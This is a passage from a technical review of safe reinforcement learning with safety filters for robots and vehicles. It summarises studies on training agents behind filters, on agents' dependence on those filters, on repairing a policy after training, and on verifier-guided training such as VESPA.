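*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train behind a safety filter, concentrate on the task, and still learn the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. This answers a common objection that training with the layer necessarily limits how good the agent can become. The proof does not show how quickly a real algorithm would learn that policy. The agent is also restricted to the actions the layer allows, so if the layer rejects most safe ways across a junction, even the best policy behind it will be slow.

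Some recent work tries to train agents to work well with their safety layer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with the same filter they will have later, so that they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the agent through a filter, but uses separate networks for safety and the task. The agent's reward contains no safety term, so the agent never has to trade safety against task performance. Both studies use learned filters, and *FAITH* states that its proof does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller.

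In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent learned to choose the path of a drifting car. The filter made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later, as the agent's own choices became safer. The agent also learned faster and earned more reward with the filter than without it. So an agent does not always become dependent on its filter, although drifting is very different from avoiding other road users.

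Adding a safety reward can reduce an agent's dependence on a safety filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained agents to move among obstacles with a control barrier filter, a safety reward, both or neither. Agents trained with the filter alone did well while it was active but much worse without it. Agents trained with both could still reach the goal without the filter.

Even in a car that must keep its safety layer on to maintain a hard guarantee, the agent's behaviour without the layer matters because the guarantee's assumptions can fail. If a sensor misses a vehicle, the layer may approve a dangerous action, and then only the agent's learned behaviour can prevent a crash. An agent that has never had to avoid danger itself offers little protection. This is a reason to include some training without the layer in simulation.

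### Repairing a policy after training

Developers can also keep a trained policy and correct its actions only where it is unsafe. Guan and Li leave the original driving network unchanged and train a second network to produce corrections. A gate switches the corrections on when the original policy would eventually lead to a collision but the car can still recover. It switches them off once the original policy can drive on safely. This avoids a common problem with retraining, where fixing the policy in one situation makes it worse in others.

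*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed safety proofs to choose what the agent should practise. A verifier checks a finished decision-tree policy from every permitted starting state. If it finds a possible violation, the software traces the path back several steps and starts half of the new training runs from there. The agent then practises situations that it might almost never meet by chance, and the verifier checks the updated policy.

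On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, this raised the average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. On a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a fully verified policy. High reward was a poor indicator of safety in the pole-balancing task. The verifier could not prove any of the policies with a near-maximum reward safe for all 200 steps, and it could prove one of them safe for only 27.

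Once such a proof succeeds, the policy needs no interventions within the verified conditions. But both tasks have very few state variables and no other road users. For an agent in traffic, König and colleagues' idea may be more useful without the complete proof. A developer could collect the moments when the safety layer rejects every action and start extra training runs a few seconds before each one.
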